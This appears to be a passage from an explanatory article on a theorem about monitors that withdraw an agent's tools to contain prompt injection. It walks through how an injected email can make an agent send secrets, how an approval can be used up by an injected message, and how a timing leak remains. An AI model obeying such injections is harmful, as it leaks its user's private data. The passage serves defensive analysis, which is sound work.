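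The first condition excludes agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, like the mail assistant described at the start. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. An operator can still take away these agents' tools after they read untrusted content, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The timing of limits on an agent's tools also matters. Suppose the agent's plan includes asking the monitor to withdraw its sending tool. If the agent asks after reading both an email and a secret, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. If it asks after reading the email but before reading the secret, the injection can still make it send private data left in its memory from earlier work. Only asking before it reads any untrusted content prevents both leaks.

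An injection that can run several steps may not need a forbidden tool, because it could overwrite a value that the plan will later send legitimately. Dongol also leaves out tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, and attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, as a fraudulent payment can. In practice, a fence that withdrew the payment tool would prevent the payment, but the theorem covers only what the attacker learns.

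Limiting an agent's actions interferes with some tasks more than others. For example, an agent that loses the ability to send email after reading one can't reply to it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same ability. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure by this definition, so someone has to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete. His 25 example agents are small tests of particular mechanisms and don't provide an estimate of how much work a real office assistant would lose.

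User approval can restore some of the lost usefulness, depending on what the user approves. If the system treats approval of a reply as permission to send any one message, an injection can use that permission first to send private data, and the system then refuses the real reply. Approving the exact message prevents this substitution but leaves a small leak to an attacker who can measure timing. If an injection tries to send the private data early, the monitor allows it only when the data happens to match the approved reply, so the attacker can infer the match from a message that arrives one step early.

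The building firm would probably need exact approval, since its agent can't pay an invoice without reading it. The owner would approve a specific amount to a specific account, and no injection could change them afterwards. The owner would still have to phone the timber supplier to check whose account it is.
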